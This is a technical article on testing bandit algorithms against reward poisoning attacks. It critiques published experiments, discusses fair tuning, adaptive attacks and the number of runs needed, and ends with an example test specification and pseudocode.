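In *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, a variant with no proven guarantee had significantly lower regret than every other learner, including the paper's main algorithm. Unlike the main algorithm, the variant never restarts LinUCB, and it uses Exp3 to choose a new assumed budget in every round instead of once per interval. The paper's explanation is that restarting throws away useful data.

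The number of candidate budgets may matter just as much. If the noise level is σ = 0.1, as in the simulated rewards, the paper's formula gives intervals of about 22,000 rounds, or 45 intervals in a million rounds. Exp3 has 28 candidate budgets, ranging from 0 to about 67 million, so it can try each one less than twice on average. Twenty of the 28 are larger than the true budget of 100 and make the learner explore too much.

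Exp3 could hardly learn from so few trials anyway. The paper gives two formulas for how often Exp3 should choose at random. One makes every choice random, while the other makes Exp3 repeat its first choice in nearly every interval, however badly that choice worked. The variant without restarts, by contrast, gives Exp3 a million choices. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the main algorithm can learn a suitable budget.

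### Budgets inside and outside the guarantees

*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* compared its robust learner with UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling on five arms, over 5,000 rounds and ten runs. It tested them against the oracle attack and a tailored attack from Jun and colleagues. In the main test, the attack budget, C, was 25. Regret kept rising quickly for UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling but levelled off early for the robust learner, whether or not it was given C.

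When C is unknown, the learner is set up to handle a budget of √(T ln K/K), which is about 40 for five arms and 5,000 rounds, so the guarantee covers the main budget of 25. According to the paper, this level was chosen because it was high enough to defeat ordinary learners but too low to cause high regret in the robust one. In tests with larger budgets, regret grew almost linearly with the budget when C was known and rose rapidly past a threshold when C was unknown, both of which match the theory.

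The proof's regret bound contains the constant 72(e⁶⁴ + 5), or about 4.5 × 10²⁹, so it is useless for predicting regret over 5,000 rounds. One purpose of the simulations was to show that regret is far lower in practice.

The results are harder to interpret because the paper gives neither the arms' means nor a rule for handling altered rewards below 0. Genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the attack model doesn't limit altered rewards. At a budget of 25, plain UCB could fail whether or not rewards were cut off at 0, but its regret at small budgets depends on which rule the simulation used.

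The paper also tested a linear version on five arms with five features, again for 5,000 rounds, and compared it with LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and CW-OFUL, the weighted robust learner from He and colleagues. With an attack budget of 200, the ordinary learners almost never found the best arm, while robust Thompson sampling almost always did after an early learning period. Across budgets, it did slightly worse than CW-OFUL when both were given C and significantly better when neither was, especially at large budgets.

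For unknown C, however, the guarantees of both robust learners hold only up to a budget of about √5,000 ≈ 71. Neither theorem covers a budget of 200, so the good results there are better evidence about the two attacks than about the guarantees. A different attack with the same budget might have defeated either learner.

| Robust learner that doesn't know C | Rounds | Budget in the main test | Largest budget the theorem covers |
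|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Thompson sampling, ordinary arms | 5,000 | 25 | about 40 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, linear | 5,000 | 200 | about 71 |
| Robust Phased Elimination | 40,000 | 150 | about 0.05 |

The robust learner for unknown C in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* also did well outside its guarantee, in ten runs of the early flip-θ attack. The theorem guarantees sublinear regret only if C grows more slowly than T^(1/4). The largest attack had a recalculated corruption level of about 170, which is below T^(1/4) only if the run lasts more than 800 million rounds.

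In that experiment, three of the five learners, including both robust ones, were also given the noise level of each reward and used it to give noisier rewards less weight. The third, which was not robust, did much better than the standard learner even without an attack. It is therefore the right baseline for the robust learners, because comparing them with the standard learner would mix the benefit of robustness with the benefit of having the noise levels.

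### Attackers trained against the learner

In all these tests, researchers designed the attack by hand. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, used reinforcement learning to find attacks instead, and also trained a learner to withstand them. The learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. They first trained it on many simulated bandit problems to predict the best arm from a history of pulls and rewards. On a new problem, its parameters stay fixed and it adapts only by using the growing history as input, which is called in-context learning.

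They then trained the transformer and a set of attackers at the same time. Each attacker has five offsets, one per arm, which it adds to that arm's reward in poisoned rounds. Training adjusts the offsets to minimize the learner's clean reward, with a penalty if the square root of the sum of the squared offsets exceeds a limit, usually 3. The attacker can poison a random 10%, 20% or 40% of rounds, and no total budget limits it.

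The limit of 3 allows large distortions. If an attacker lowered the best arm's reward by 2 and raised the worst arm's by 2 in 40% of rounds, the difference between their average rewards would shift by 1.6, although all true means lie between 0 and 1. Doing so in 10% of rounds would shift the difference by 0.4.

The main test used five arms with random means, noise of σ = 0.3 and 500 rounds. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained separate attackers against each learner and then tested every learner against all the attackers. They tested the attack-trained transformer only on attackers from a different training run. They also used random offsets and clean rewards as baselines. The table shows average regret over ten repetitions with 40% of rounds poisoned. A learner that pulled arms at random would have a regret of about 167.

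| Learner | Attacker trained against that learner | Attacker trained against the attack-trained transformer | Random offsets | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-trained transformer | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Transformer without attack training | 59.4 | 63.6 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 106.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 92.5 | 102.9 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
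| UCB | 88.1 | 104.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB with trimmed means, tuned | 82.5 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Against trained attackers, the attack-trained transformer had by far the lowest regret. Part of its advantage comes from training on problems drawn from the same distribution as the test problems. The transformer without attack training also had this advantage, and it already did much better than Thompson sampling. Attack training then reduced regret from about 60 to 24.

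The ranking changes with random offsets. The attack-trained transformer had the highest regret of the six learners by a small margin, and UCB with trimmed means had the lowest. The transformer's regret was also higher against random offsets than against any of the trained attackers, where it reached at most 29.8, so its low regret in the first two columns isn't a worst case.

The trained attacks weren't the strongest possible against the other learners either. Thompson sampling had a regret of 94.3 under attackers trained against it, but 106.3 under attackers trained against the transformer. In another test, Sasnauskas and colleagues raised the limit on the offsets from 3 to 5, and Thompson sampling's regret under the transformer's attackers fell from about 107 to 65. An attacker with the higher limit could still have used the smaller offsets, so its 20 rounds of training must not have found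 the best attack. Regret under a trained attacker is therefore a lower bound on the regret the best attack would cause.

The results for UCB with trimmed means depend heavily on how many rounds the attacker poisons. This learner, from Niss and Tewari, is given the poisoned share and trims by that amount. If the attacker makes 10% of an arm's rewards very low, the arm's trimmed average is only about 0.06 too low. At 40%, trimming removes all the false rewards but also the top two-thirds of the genuine ones, so the average is about 0.33 too low. The best two of five random arms typically differ by about 0.17, so an error of 0.06 is usually tolerable but one of 0.33 is not. With 10% of rounds poisoned, the trimmed learner's regret was 18.9, compared with 27.8 for Thompson sampling and 14.1 for the attack-trained transformer.

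A smaller limit on the reward offsets nearly removes the transformer's advantage. With a limit of 1 and 40% of rounds poisoned, its regret was 29.3, compared with 34.3 for Thompson sampling. Without an attack, its regret was 14.7, compared with 8.7 for Thompson sampling. An operator who expects only weak attacks would gain little from attack training.

### Attackers with memory

The attackers in the earlier table add the same offset to an arm every time they poison it. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained transformer attackers, which choose each change based on the history of pulls and clean rewards. This table compares the two kinds with 40% of rounds poisoned. All the attackers were trained for 400 rounds against attack-trained transformers.

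| Learner | Fixed offsets | Attacker with memory | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on fixed offsets | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| Transformer trained on attackers with memory | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 90.2 | 9.1 |
| UCB | 101.3 | 94.3 | 16.0 |
| UCB with trimmed means, tuned | 88.4 | 85.1 | 15.8 |

Training the transformer on fixed offsets gave it almost no protection against attackers with memory. Its regret rose from 22.8 to 88.1, about the same as for the bandit algorithms it had beaten easily. Training on attackers with memory lowered its regret against them to 37.1, but it then did worse against fixed offsets and without an attack. The figures for attackers with memory have margins of error of about 20 for every learner except the one trained against them.

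Attackers with memory also need far fewer poisoned rounds. With 10% of rounds poisoned, they raised Thompson sampling's regret to about 103, whereas fixed offsets raised it to only about 28. A test that uses only fixed offsets at this poisoning rate would greatly underestimate how vulnerable Thompson sampling is.

### Recommended settings that were too cautious

The robust Thompson sampling in the first table is barely robust. Sasnauskas and colleagues first tried its designers' recommended settings, which assume an attack budget of 12.7 when the true budget is unknown and there are 500 rounds. With these settings, regret without an attack was 49.3, compared with 8.9 for ordinary Thompson sampling. When attackers poisoned 20% of rounds, regret was 73.2, compared with 48.6 for ordinary Thompson sampling.

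The extra regret without an attack is close to what theory predicts. A learner that assumes a corruption budget of 12.7 should incur about that much extra regret on each of the four inferior arms, or about 51 in total; the actual difference was about 40. Setting the assumed budget to the true amount of corruption, about 120 with 40% of rounds poisoned, also gave worse results than ordinary Thompson sampling.

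Sasnauskas and colleagues then tuned the assumed budget and chose 0.5, which gave the best results. At that value, the learner is almost identical to ordinary Thompson sampling, which explains why the two have such similar regrets in the table.

These results are consistent with the earlier success of robust Thompson sampling. In the original study's main test, the attacker changed rewards by a total of at most 25 over 5,000 rounds, or 0.005 per round. Here the attacker changed them by about 0.24 per round, nearly 50 times as much. The guarantee for a known budget is of order KC, which is 5 × 120 = 600 even before constants. This bound is uninformative at this level of corruption, because no learner can lose more than 500 in 500 rounds when all means lie between 0 and 1.

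The linear test, which used ten arms with two features, had the same problem. It included the version of LinUCB from *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* that allows for a known attack budget. With the recommended allowance, this version's regret without an attack was about 111, compared with 3.5 for ordinary LinUCB. Sasnauskas and colleagues divided the allowance by the number of rounds, which reduced regret without an attack to 2.9. With 40% of rounds poisoned, however, the adjusted version's regret was 37.5, practically the same as ordinary LinUCB's 37.7.

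The attack-trained transformer had a regret of 2.5 under the same attack. But all the linear problems, in both training and testing, used the same ten feature vectors. The transformer could learn during training which combinations of rewards were plausible for those ten arms, while LinUCB started each problem with only their features. The test doesn't show how well the transformer would do on arms it wasn't trained on.

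## How to run and report a comparison

If researchers change a learner after tuning the attack, the attack is still tuned to the old version. Researchers who choose the measure of success after seeing the results can make almost any learner look good. It is therefore best to settle the rules of the attack first, then the rewards and learners, then the attacks, and to run the final test only once.

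### The rules of the attack

Start by listing what the attacker knows. Security researchers use labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" for this, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, complain that different papers use the same word for slightly different things. They recommend going through each piece of knowledge separately. For a bandit test, the list should answer these questions:

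- Does the attacker see the pull and the clean reward before changing the reward?
- Does it know the true means?
- Does it know the learner's algorithm and settings, including the budget the learner assumes?
- Does it know the learner's random draws in advance, or only their distribution?

Some learners, such as BARBAR, have a guarantee only against a weak attacker. They should also be tested separately against a weak attacker, because a failure against a strong one doesn't contradict that guarantee.

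The next step is to decide which rewards are possible and how to measure the attack cost. The cost should be based on the change that reaches the learner, not the change the attacker attempted. In the earlier example, the attacker wants to subtract 2.45 from a reward of 0.9, but the reward can't go below 0, so the cost is 0.9.

The result of a comparison can depend on whether rewards have a floor. For the two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.4, with σ = 0.1 and 5,000 rounds, a single subtraction of about 26.4 keeps the version of UCB that allows for a budget of 25 away from the better arm if there is no floor. With a floor at 0, the attacker has to turn about 79 rewards into zeros, a total change of about 71. If a paper doesn't mention clipping, readers can't tell which of these totals applies.

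Once the rules are set, researchers can make a claim that others can test, such as "Over 5,000 rounds, regret stays below 100 in at least 95% of runs against any attacker who sees each pull, knows the arms' mean rewards and the algorithm, keeps rewards between 0 and 1, and changes them by at most 25 in total."

### The same rewards and the same budget

It helps to draw each run's clean rewards in advance and store them in a table with one row per arm. The nth pull of arm i then yields the nth reward in row i for every learner. If the best arm starts badly, it does so for every learner, so that kind of luck can't explain why one did worse than another. For a weak attacker, the table needs a reward for every arm in every round, because this attacker sees them all before the pull.

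Each learner in the comparison should face the same clean rewards, but the attacker should run separately against each one. A strong attacker reacts to each pull, so replaying the poisoned rewards from one learner's run to another would remove the attacker's main advantage. The environment, the learner and the attacker also need separate random seeds. Otherwise one extra random draw by the learner could change the noise in all later rewards.

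The attacker has the same budget C against every learner, and when too little remains for a full change, it makes a smaller one with what is left. It helps to record how much of the budget the attacker used and when it ran out. If the budget was gone by round 110 of 5,000, the run mostly measured how the learner recovers. If the attacker succeeded with some of the budget left, a larger budget would have made little difference.

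The test should include C = 0 for every learner. This shows how much regret robustness adds when nobody attacks. Runs without an attack also reveal faulty learners. When Sasnauskas and colleagues first ran UCB with trimmed means, set for 10% poisoned rounds, its regret was about 79 with no attack. The learner gave very low scores to arms it had pulled only once. After they changed its bonus, regret fell to about 9.

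### Budgets on both sides of the threshold

Testing a robust learner at only one attack budget reveals little, because its regret may stay flat as the budget grows and then rise steeply. The table shows this for the two-armed example. The attacker sets the better arm's rewards to 0 until its budget runs out. The figures are estimates of total regret calculated from the learners' formulas, not simulation results, and they ignore noise.

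| Attack budget | UCB | UCB with five times the bonus | UCB with an allowance for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 30 | 31 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 90 | 31 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 470 | 120 |
| 60 | 2,500 | 820 | 320 |
| 70 | 2,500 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 80 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2,500 |

The robust learner has no extra regret up to the attack budget it allows for. Its regret is still fairly low at 50, then rises from 320 to 2,000 as the budget goes from 60 to 70. A test with budgets of 25, 50 and 100 would show the collapse but not how sudden it is. A better test starts with widely spaced budgets and adds more where the results change quickly. For a learner that doesn't know C, the budgets should lie on both sides of the point where its guarantee ends. For robust Thompson sampling with two arms and 5,000 rounds, that point is about 42.

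In practice, an operator doesn't know the attacker's budget, so the test should also include learners that assume the wrong one. Wang and colleagues call their elimination learner "robust-or-not" because it loses its guarantee if the true budget exceeds the assumed one. In the two-armed example with a true budget of 25, overestimating the budget fourfold does much less harm than underestimating it fivefold. The robust version of UCB has a regret of about 31 if it assumes 25, about 105 if it assumes 100, and about 110 if it assumes 10. If it assumes 5, it never recovers and its regret is about 2,500.

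### Fair tuning and a wider bonus

Researchers usually tune their own learner more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Bogunovic and colleagues, for example, adjusted the constants of Robust Phased Elimination but reported only one setting each for LinUCB and Thompson sampling. In a fair test, researchers try the same number of settings for every learner, on the same practice problems, and judge them by the same criterion.

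That criterion should include regret under attack, for instance by averaging regret over runs with and without one, so that an ordinary learner can adapt to attacks too. Tuning only for regret without an attack favours settings with as little exploration as possible, which are also the easiest to attack. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that learners with the lowest possible average regret are fragile even without an attack.

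The comparison also needs plain UCB with a larger bonus, because extra exploration alone makes a learner harder to mislead. Choosing a bonus that gives plain UCB the same regret as the robust learner at C = 0 makes it possible to measure how much the robust learner's design adds. In the two-armed example, this bonus is about five times the usual one.

At a budget of 25, the larger bonus alone reduces regret from 2,500 to 90, and the robust learner's allowance reduces it further to 31. Most of the improvement over plain UCB therefore comes from exploring more. The allowance clearly helps at budgets up to 60, but at 70 the learner with the larger bonus does better. Comparing the robust learner only with plain UCB would make the whole improvement seem to come from the allowance.

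Ablations remove one part of an algorithm at a time to isolate its effect. Bogunovic and colleagues included a version of their elimination algorithm without the allowance for corruption, which separates the effect of the allowance from the effect of eliminating arms in phases.

The noise level a learner is designed for also needs checking. Fan and Glynn show that if the best arm's rewards vary more than this level, the learner's average regret can grow almost linearly even without an attacker. If the simulated noise is larger than the σ in UCB's bonus, experimenters may blame the attacker for a failure caused by the wrong σ.

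### Attacks fitted to each learner

A learner's regret under one particular attack is only a lower bound on the most regret that an attacker with the same budget could cause. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting imbalance, in which one successful attack is enough to break a defence, but the defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Although simulation can't show that, it can at least include attacks designed for the learner being tested.

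The best attack differs even between closely related learners. In the table, the attacker lowers the better arm's rewards. If it instead used the same budget of 25 to raise the worse arm's rewards, plain UCB would soon find the better arm, and its regret would fall from 2,500 to about 31. The robust version's regret would rise from 31 to about 60. Someone who tested both learners only with the second attack would conclude that the robust one is worse.

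Research on image classifiers shows how hard it is to test defences well. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make the classifier give the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against such images, all from a 2018 conference. Seven worked by making it difficult to calculate how to change the image, and the researchers got around six of these completely and the seventh partly.

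After that, most designers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which came with such tests, and broke or substantially weakened every one. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

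Running the oracle attack with a margin of 0.01 against every learner repeats this mistake. The margin alone can decide whether the attack does any harm, and the attack needs to start later against Robust Phased Elimination than against LinUCB. The target matters too. Bogunovic and colleagues always used the first arm as the target because they generated all arms' features in the same way, so any fixed choice would have the same effect on average. But an attacker who knows the means could pick the most damaging target in each problem.

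For each learner and each budget, the attacker should try a range of margins, starting times and targets, and the final test should use the combination that caused the most regret. The search should also cover different random draws by the learner. Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked it using a few fixed random patterns, and it still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. When Athalye and colleagues optimised the attack over the whole range of random changes, accuracy fell to zero. An attack on Thompson sampling tuned on a single random seed may look weak for the same reason.

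The search for the worst attack and the final test need separate runs. Suppose 20 versions of an attack all have a 20% success rate, and a researcher tries each in ten independent runs. The chance that at least one version succeeds in five or more of its ten runs is nearly 50%. Reporting that version's result would greatly exaggerate the danger, but testing it again in new runs would remove this bias.

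Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the most successful attack for each image, but this doesn't carry over to bandits. An attacker can try many changes to an image before using any of them, but it gets only one attempt at a bandit run. Choosing the most successful attack for each run afterwards would assume the attacker knew the noise in advance, which it couldn't have.

A few checks can reveal a weak attack:

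- With an unlimited budget and enough rounds, the oracle attack should succeed against any low-regret learner for ordinary arms. If it doesn't, the program probably has a mistake.
- A larger budget should never reduce the regret under the best attack, since the attacker can leave the extra money unspent.
- Random changes of the same size shouldn't do more damage than a tuned attack.

The trained attackers in Sasnauskas and colleagues' study failed versions of the last two checks. In the same study, attackers trained on a poor learner were less effective against Thompson sampling. With 10% of rounds poisoned, those trained on the faulty version of UCB with trimmed means raised its regret to about 22, compared with between 27 and 29 for those trained on other learners.

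Weak attacks are also poor for training. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model trained on weak attacks won't resist strong ones, and Sasnauskas and colleagues' results agree. In their test, attackers that had been trained against the original transformer poisoned 40% of rounds. Regret was about 60 for a transformer with no attack training, about 40 for one trained on random offsets, and about 24 for one trained on learned attacks.

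New attacks need the same scrutiny as new defences. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on adversarial examples, observes that reviewers have come to expect near perfection from new defences because earlier ones were broken, while standards for attack papers have stayed more relaxed. It argues that this discourages researchers from improving defences at all. For bandits, it is reasonable to report partial protection as partial, along with its trade-offs, and to compare each new attack with random reward changes of the same total size.

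The table lists the main attacks and the weakness each one tests. A good selection includes at least one attack that targets the feature that is supposed to make the learner robust.

| Attack | Weakness it tests | What to tune |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle attack | the learner soon stops trying arms that look worse | margin, target |
| Zeros for all arms, then only for non-target arms | early rewards count heavily in the average | length of both stages |
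| Raising the target's rewards | a large bonus or allowance keeps bad arms in play | target, amount per pull |
| Flip-θ | a shared θ spreads false evidence to all arms | first and last round |
| Top-N | the learner can't bring back an arm it has dropped | N, starting phase |
| A few extreme rewards at random | averages are sensitive to outliers | share of rounds, size |
| The same small change to every reward from an arm | medians and trimmed means shift with the rewards | size, choice of arms |
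| Trained attacker with memory | the learner has only seen attacks that repeat themselves | training time, learner used for training |

### How many runs

Under attack, a learner often either recovers or gets stuck, with few outcomes in between. Suppose it gets stuck in 20% of runs, with a regret of 2,500, and has a regret of 30 in the rest. The average is 524, which is far from the regret of any single run. With ten runs, the standard error of this average is about 310, so an interval of two standard errors on either side goes from about −100 to 1,150, even though regret can't be negative.

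Counting how often the attack succeeds is more informative, but ten runs are too few for that as well. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of failing in all ten runs. If it succeeds in two of the ten, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from roughly 3% to 56%. With 40 successes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%.

An attack that rarely succeeds takes many more runs to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a researcher needs 14 runs if the attack succeeds 20% of the time, 59 if it succeeds 5% of the time, and 299 if it succeeds 1% of the time. If an attack fails in all of 200 runs, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.8%.

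Large losses also occur without an attacker. Fan and Glynn prove that, for learners with the lowest possible average regret, the probability of regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to values of x proportional to T. The average regret grows like log T, but the average squared regret grows at least roughly like T. A few very bad runs therefore account for most of the variation, and error bars from ten runs will usually not reflect them.

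These losses typically begin when the best arm returns poor rewards on its first few pulls. A front-loaded attack deliberately causes the same thing. Some runs under attack would therefore have had these losses anyway, and running each learner on the same clean rewards with C = 0 shows which ones.

Fan and Glynn also show that more exploration makes such losses rarer. If UCB's exploration increases by a factor of 1 + b, the probability of a regret above x falls roughly as 1/x^(1+b). If these formulas held exactly, doubling the exploration would reduce the chance of a regret above 500 from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250,000. This is another reason to include UCB with a larger bonus, since it may have fewer bad runs than plain UCB, with or without an attacker.

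Studies of deep reinforcement learning have the same difficulty, because each run takes so much computation that researchers can do only a handful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) re-examined results on a set of Atari games and found that a proper statistical analysis often led to different conclusions from a comparison of average or median scores. It recommends reporting intervals and performance profiles. For a bandit test, a performance profile is a curve showing the share of runs with regret above each value x. If a learner gets stuck in 20% of runs, the curve has a long, easily visible flat stretch at 20%.

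The same paper recommends the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. That is a poor choice here because if an attack succeeds in 20% of runs, the interquartile mean discards all of those runs and gives a regret of 30, as though the attack had never worked.

A results table should therefore give the success rate with its interval, the median and 95th percentile of regret, and the mean with its interval. The researcher should define success and choose the percentile before the test. Showing each learner's worst runs, as Bogunovic and colleagues did, can reveal failures, but it is a bad way to compare learners because the worst run depends heavily on luck and on the number of runs. If a learner fails 5% of the time, its worst run will be a failure in 40% of experiments with ten runs and in 87% of experiments with 40 runs. Because all learners play on the same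 tables of rewards, it is more reliable to count the runs in which one learner fails and the other doesn't.

### An example specification

The following design compares the robust version of UCB with ordinary learners under a strong attacker. The rewards are uniformly distributed within 0.1 of each arm's mean. They therefore always lie between 0 and 1, and σ = 0.1 is a safe noise level for UCB. Normally distributed rewards would need clipping, which changes the means. For example, with σ = 0.1, clipping at 1 lowers a mean of 0.9 to about 0.892.

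| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Problem | 5 arms, means drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9 for each run, 5,000 rounds |
| Order of moves | attacker sees the pull and the clean reward, then changes the reward |
| Attacker's knowledge | true means, the learner's algorithm and settings, all past pulls and rewards, but not future random draws |
| Limits | poisoned rewards between 0 and 1 |
| Attack cost | sum of the changes that reach the learner |
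| Budgets | 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, with extra values wherever the success rate jumps |
| Ordinary learners | UCB, Thompson sampling, and UCB with its bonus increased until its regret at C = 0 matches the robust learner's |
| Robust learner | UCB with an allowance for 25, plus versions that assume 5 and 100 |
| Tuning the learners | 8 settings each for UCB and Thompson sampling, 100 practice problems, lowest average regret over C = 0 and C = 25 under untuned standard attacks |
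| Attacks | oracle attack, two-stage zeros, raising the target, and random changes as a control |
| Tuning the attacks | every inferior arm as target, margins of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and the largest possible, starts in rounds 1, 100 and 1,000, on 200 other practice problems |
| Final test | 200 new problems, using the most damaging attack for each learner and budget |
| Successful attack | regret of more than 50 in the last 1,000 rounds |
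| Results | success rate, median, 95th percentile and mean of total regret, with 95% intervals, and the average amount spent |

The definition of success uses only the last 1,000 rounds, so it separates learners that are still losing from those that started badly and recovered. Running the budgets near the jump for 20,000 rounds would show whether the learners that were stuck after 5,000 rounds recover later.

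Before the main test, the program should reproduce the two-armed table. Noise will shift the results a little, but a regret of 500 where the table has 31 would point to a mistake in the program or in the estimate. In the final test, each run proceeds as follows:

```
for each test problem p = 1 to 200:
    draw the true means mu[1..5]
    draw the clean rewards X[i][n] for n = 1 to 5000

    for each learner L and each budget C:
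        A = most damaging attack on L at budget C in the practice runs
        reset L and A, with separate random seeds based on p
        N[i] = 0 for every arm i
        left = C
        regret = 0

        for t = 1 to 5000:
            i = arm that L pulls
            N[i] = N[i] + 1
            clean = X[i][N[i]]

            # the attacker moves after the pull
            proposed = A(i, clean, mu, history)
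            proposed = min(max(proposed, 0), 1)
            change = clean - proposed

            # it can't spend more than it has left
            if |change| > left:
                change = sign(change) * left
            left = left - |change|

            # the learner receives only the poisoned reward
            update L with arm i and reward clean - change
            add the pull and both rewards to A's history

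            # regret uses the true means
            regret = regret + max(mu) - mu[i]
            if t == 4000:
                regret_at_4000 = regret

        success = (regret - regret_at_4000 > 50)
        save p, L, C, A, regret, success, C - left and N
```
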